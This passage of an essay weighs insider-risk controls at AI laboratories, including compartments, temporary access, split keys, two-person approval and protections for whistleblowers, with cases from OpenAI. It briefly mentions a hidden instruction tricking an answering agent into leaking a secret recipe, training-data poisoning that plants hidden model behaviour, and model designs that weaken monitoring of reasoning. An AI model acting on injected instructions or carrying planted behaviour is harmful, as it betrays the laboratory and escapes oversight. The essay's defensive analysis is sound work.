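At ISL2 she gets only a summary, but that limit depends on managers' judgement and on a culture in which people expect to have to justify sharing information more widely. A colleague trying to help could still send her the recipe in a message.

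At ISL3 the laboratory writes the boundaries down. The recipe belongs to a compartment with the code name ALPINE, and Dr Chen's work belongs to SUMMIT. Each compartment has a list of members, who sign a confidentiality agreement specific to it. The login system enforces the list, so Dr Chen cannot open any ALPINE file. With the approval of ALPINE's owner, an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, then sends it to SUMMIT through a logged channel. This is the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT, so the monitoring system raises an alert. An insider who asked one compartment after another for material would leave a record of requests.

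At ISL4, two ALPINE members have to approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so the summary has to pass through a transfer system that nobody can operate alone. Dr Chen's copy carries a unique marker. If she uses part of it in her own document, the operating system tags that document too and restricts where she can send it.

At ISL5 she does not even know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes to administrators who are allowed to know that ALPINE exists but not to see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary inside a guarded building, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device, because no network connects the compartments. Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one at a time. Moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period.

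An adversary who wants everything at ISL5 has to recruit someone in each compartment, so a complete theft gets harder as the number of compartments grows. Legitimate questions also take more work to answer. Dr Chen gets roughly the same summary from ISL2 upwards, but at ISL5 at least four other people have to handle it. The scenario doesn't include timings, but if the process takes two days, agents that could have used the answer overnight will have to wait or work on something else.

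### A supervisor with many compartments

The ISL5 rule conflicts with using agents to let one person run several projects. If each compartment held four secrets, a supervisor who needed 12 would have to belong to at least three compartments. Even at ISL3, the monitoring system should raise an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. Such a supervisor might do this every day.

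Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard on researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas, but they don't discuss people who supervise agents. They apply the rule only to the most sensitive compartments and allow a set of closely related compartments to count as one. A laboratory could therefore seal off a few projects, each with its own full-time supervisors, and let other supervisors work across the rest.

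There are at least three ways to go further. No laboratory is known to have tried any of them with research agents, so their effects are hypothetical.

A laboratory could confine every supervisor to one compartment. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory divides its 40 secrets into ten compartments of four and assigns five of its 50 supervisors to each. Each supervisor can then access 10 per cent of the secrets instead of 20, and the expected loss from supervisors falls from 2.0 to 1.0 per cent a year. Forty compartments would cut the loss to 0.25 per cent, but most would have only one supervisor, with nobody to take over the work or question an odd request. The staff who maintain the membership lists would need watching, because they could add themselves. Compartments would slow the laboratory most when priorities change, because a supervisor whose project ends could not help with one in another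 compartment until somebody had reviewed the transfer.

A supervisor could instead oversee many compartments but see only summaries. Someone inside each compartment would read the transcripts, and the supervisor would decide which projects get more computing time. A prose summary can give away a compact idea, so to protect the idea as well as the recipe, the laboratory could use a fixed form that records the computing saved, the number of repeat runs and the result on unseen data, without describing the method. A release officer with access to the compartment would have to check that each form was accurate and revealed nothing extra. Without knowing the methods, the supervisor could no longer suggest using a trick from one project to solve a problem in another. If he doubted a result, he would have to ask for an independent repeat inside the compartment, which could take days.

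Agents could also pass limited answers between compartments. An agent inside ALPINE could read the recipe, work out how its efficiency depends on the data and send Dr Chen a few numbers. This might take the agent minutes, where a researcher would need an afternoon, and neither Dr Chen nor her agents would see the recipe.

But a person can combine short answers to work out the details. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 possibilities (2<sup>5</sup>), enough to recover the two forgotten settings in the earlier training-trick example, which had only 25 combinations. The laboratory would need to limit the number of questions each person asks and the total asked by colleagues who might pool their answers.

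It would also have to record who asked each question and why, because an employee can use a permitted tool for a bad purpose. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an OpenAI conference room, also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a republished Reuters report from November 2026, describes the filing.

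Whoever ran the exchange between compartments would have unusual power, because the exchange would connect records that the laboratory otherwise kept separate. An instruction hidden in a question might also trick the answering agent into revealing the recipe. At ISL5 the exchange could not run over a network, so somebody would have to carry each answer by hand.

### Temporary access, split keys and the two-person rule

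Infrastructure administrators are harder than supervisors to confine to one subject, because they may have to repair any project's storage. A laboratory can also restrict when they have access and what they can do alone.

Temporary privileged access, an ISL3 measure, removes an administrator's permanent right to open everything. She does routine work from an ordinary account. When a system fails, she cites the fault report to get the rights she needs on that system for a set time. Anthropic recommended a similar arrangement in *Frontier Model Security*, writing that major technology companies already used it widely and that even new AI laboratories could adopt it.

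Suppose an administrator is given temporary access to one project folder at a time, and needs two hours a month in each of 40 folders. She has a folder open for 80 of the month's roughly 730 hours. An intruder who takes over her account at a random moment has an 11 per cent chance of finding a folder open, and can reach at most one, unless the intruder can also request access in her name. But a dishonest administrator can copy each folder while she repairs it and have all 40 by the end of the month. Temporary access therefore protects better against stolen accounts than against patient insiders, although it leaves a record of every folder she opened.

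A two-person rule makes it harder for a dishonest administrator to act alone, because a colleague has to approve sensitive actions such as copying a whole project or changing an access list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require two people for access to the most sensitive secrets at ISL4 and above, and for physical transfers between the most sensitive compartments at ISL5.

Split keys use mathematics to enforce the same requirement. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number *s*. The laboratory chooses a random number *a* and gives administrator *i* the value

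*f*(*i*) = *s* + *ai*.

Each administrator then knows one point on a straight line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off *s* where *i* is zero, but one administrator alone cannot, because a line through a single point could have any value there. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share gives no information about the key.) A quadratic curve would require three people. Requiring more people makes it harder for traitors to open the records, but also makes it harder to find enough administrators when a system fails at night. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to strict operating rules, even when systems are down.

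Each of the hypothetical laboratory's five administrators has a 0.2 per cent chance of betraying it in a year. The chance that at least one does so is about 1.0 per cent. The chance of two independent betrayals in the same year is about 0.004 per cent, because there are ten possible pairs, each with a probability of 0.002<sup>2</sup>. But a dishonest administrator does not need a dishonest partner if a colleague approves the request without checking it. If colleagues do this 5 per cent of the time, the risk is about 0.05 per cent, more than ten times the risk from two independent betrayals.

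| Arrangement | Chance of a theft in a year | Share taken | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each administrator can open everything | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Each can open a fifth | 1.0% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Each can open two-fifths | 1.0% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Two-person rule, careful approvals | 0.004% | 100% | 0.004% |
| Two-person rule, 5% careless approvals | 0.05% | 100% | 0.05% |

Confining each administrator to a fifth of the records cuts the expected loss from 1.0 to 0.2 per cent without depending on anybody's vigilance. But each fifth then has only one administrator, so nobody can cover when that person is asleep or on holiday. Giving every fifth a deputy means that each administrator covers two-fifths, which raises the expected loss to 0.4 per cent.

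The two-person rule has lower figures, but they are more sensitive to the assumptions behind them. The 5 per cent chance of a careless approval applies to one attempt, and someone who can keep trying after each refusal has a better-than-even chance of success within 14 attempts (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.51). The laboratory should therefore investigate suspicious requests that a colleague refused. One betrayal may also make another more likely. If a corrupt administrator had a 10 per cent chance of recruiting a colleague, that alone would create a risk of 0.1 per cent, twice the risk from careless approvals.

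Trust between colleagues can defeat such controls. According to a February 2014 NSA memo to Congress, a civilian employee typed his password into Edward Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, which gave Snowden access to material he could not otherwise open. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues.

People also cannot approve every request from agents, which may make thousands in a night. Approvers would probably see so many harmless requests that they would stop reading them. A laboratory could instead have two people approve a project's limits once, let the agents open anything within those limits, and require new approval only for requests that go beyond them.

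### Tents and a shared repository

OpenAI has divided access to at least some of its research. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced "information tenting", which limits a project's information to people formally admitted to it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the report. An early case was o1, a reasoning model developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. Staff on that project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company began strengthening security in 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

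OpenAI's tents were awkward at first. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as SiliconANGLE reports. Over time OpenAI gave more people access to only the particular things they needed. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system separated even senior staff, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. None of these accounts measures the delay, so it is unclear whether projects lost days or months.

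Tenting also seems to have covered only part of the company's work. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own job, including sensitive ones. According to NDTV, the repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said its researchers had broken into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including this repository.

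OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository did not contain all its code or critical details of its models. Both accounts can be true, because a company can guard its main projects carefully and still leave enough in a shared repository to reveal what many other teams are doing. In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

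Project lists like OpenAI's resemble the authorisation lists of ISL3. The public accounts do not establish whether each project has its own encryption keys, as ISL4 would require, or how many people belong to several projects at once. For supervisors of agents, this overlap matters more than the keys, because if the same 20 people belonged to every project, dividing the projects would do little to limit what any one of them could take.

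Less is known about divisions inside Anthropic. In autumn 2026, the company agreed to give staff from the evaluation group METR "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its own employees not to share some categories of information with them, including model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. This restriction separates outsiders from employees, but does not show how many employees can see a model's architecture.

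### What research loses when fewer people see the whole

One drawback of compartments is that nobody may be able to combine two ideas. The hypothetical laboratory's 40 secrets form 780 possible pairs. If each of its 50 supervisors can open eight secrets chosen at random, there is about an 84 per cent chance that at least one supervisor can open both secrets in any given pair. With ten sealed compartments of four secrets each, only 60 pairs lie within a compartment, less than 8 per cent of the total. The real loss should be smaller, because most pairs are presumably useless and a sensible laboratory would put related secrets together, though it can only do that for connections it already suspects.

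Compartments can also slow people down by keeping them from knowing what their work is for. In *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman described a group of Army recruits who ran calculations for the atomic bomb without knowing their purpose. The group had solved three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to tell them what they were working on, they solved nine in three months. Feynman was recalling events from 30 years earlier, and the group had also found better ways to run the calculations, so the explanation alone may not have made them nine times as fast.

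Secrecy at another site could have killed people. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project separated uranium for the bomb, did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with much less material than dry uranium, although people in another compartment did. The workers were following their instructions, but Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist from Los Alamos, noticed that they were handling the uranium unsafely. Feynman later went to explain the danger.

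Dividing access could likewise lead an AI laboratory to overlook sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, include insiders among those who might plant hidden behaviour in a model. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to do this, even in a model with 13 billion parameters. If only the data team can open the training data, the people who train and test the model cannot look for such documents themselves. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of where data came from. An auditor could check those records without knowing how the training method works.

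### Who may raise the alarm?

Sometimes the information a company keeps secret concerns the possible danger itself. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into a leak about the internal design of its models. The three had warned colleagues that new designs might let models reason with fewer written steps. Those steps help people monitor agents, and OpenAI's staff had used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider would need to know something about the design to judge the risk, but it is one of the company's most closely guarded secrets.

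OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and they deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Hindustan Times reports that Balesni had permission to discuss a proposal on the subject, stripped of company secrets, with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI objected to the use of Signal, a messaging app it had not approved, and the researchers say it also cited their disappearing messages. The public evidence does not settle who is right.

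Wang's case also involved access that had lasted too long. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked it almost a year earlier to remove her access. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. If her account is correct, access with an expiry date would have protected both her and the executive.

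Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but the effect is plausible. Google DeepMind staff have described a different deterrent. According to Actualno's *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian account of a Washington Post report, many signed non-disparagement agreements when they joined. One employee thought the agreement's main purpose was to frighten people, whether or not Google could enforce it.

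A laboratory can keep secrets and still protect people who report problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected reporting channels at ISL2, before they require formal compartments. Anthropic has argued that the law should forbid laboratories from punishing employees who raise concerns about violations of the laboratory's safety commitments. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not give employees a general right to discuss a secret design with an outside researcher.

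Whoever receives such a report must be able to check it. If a SUMMIT researcher suspects that something in ALPINE is dangerous, an investigator who cannot open ALPINE's records may have to ask the people under suspicion. The laboratory could give the investigator temporary access, with approval from someone outside both teams. But a reporting channel does not help if the compartments prevent anyone from noticing the problem.

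Independent reviewers could look for problems that nobody has reported. METR's staff will see much of Anthropic's work, but because the arrangement excludes architectures, they may be unable to check directly for the kind of design that worried the three OpenAI researchers. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR said that the company redacted some of the findings it could share. Where a laboratory can trust its reviewers, redacting their report damages oversight less than excluding a subject from the review, because the reviewers can still examine what is kept from the public.

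Reviewers add to insider risk as well. If a reviewer could open every record all year and were as likely as everyone else to betray the hypothetical laboratory, she would add 0.2 percentage points to its expected loss, as much as five administrators who can each open a fifth of the records. The laboratory could instead let her open one randomly chosen compartment of the ten each month. Each compartment would then have a 72 per cent chance of at least one visit in a year (1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>), and she would never have access to more than a tenth of the records at once. But a danger like the one at Oak Ridge might be visible only to someone who could look at two compartments together, so the laboratory would still have to let somebody do that.
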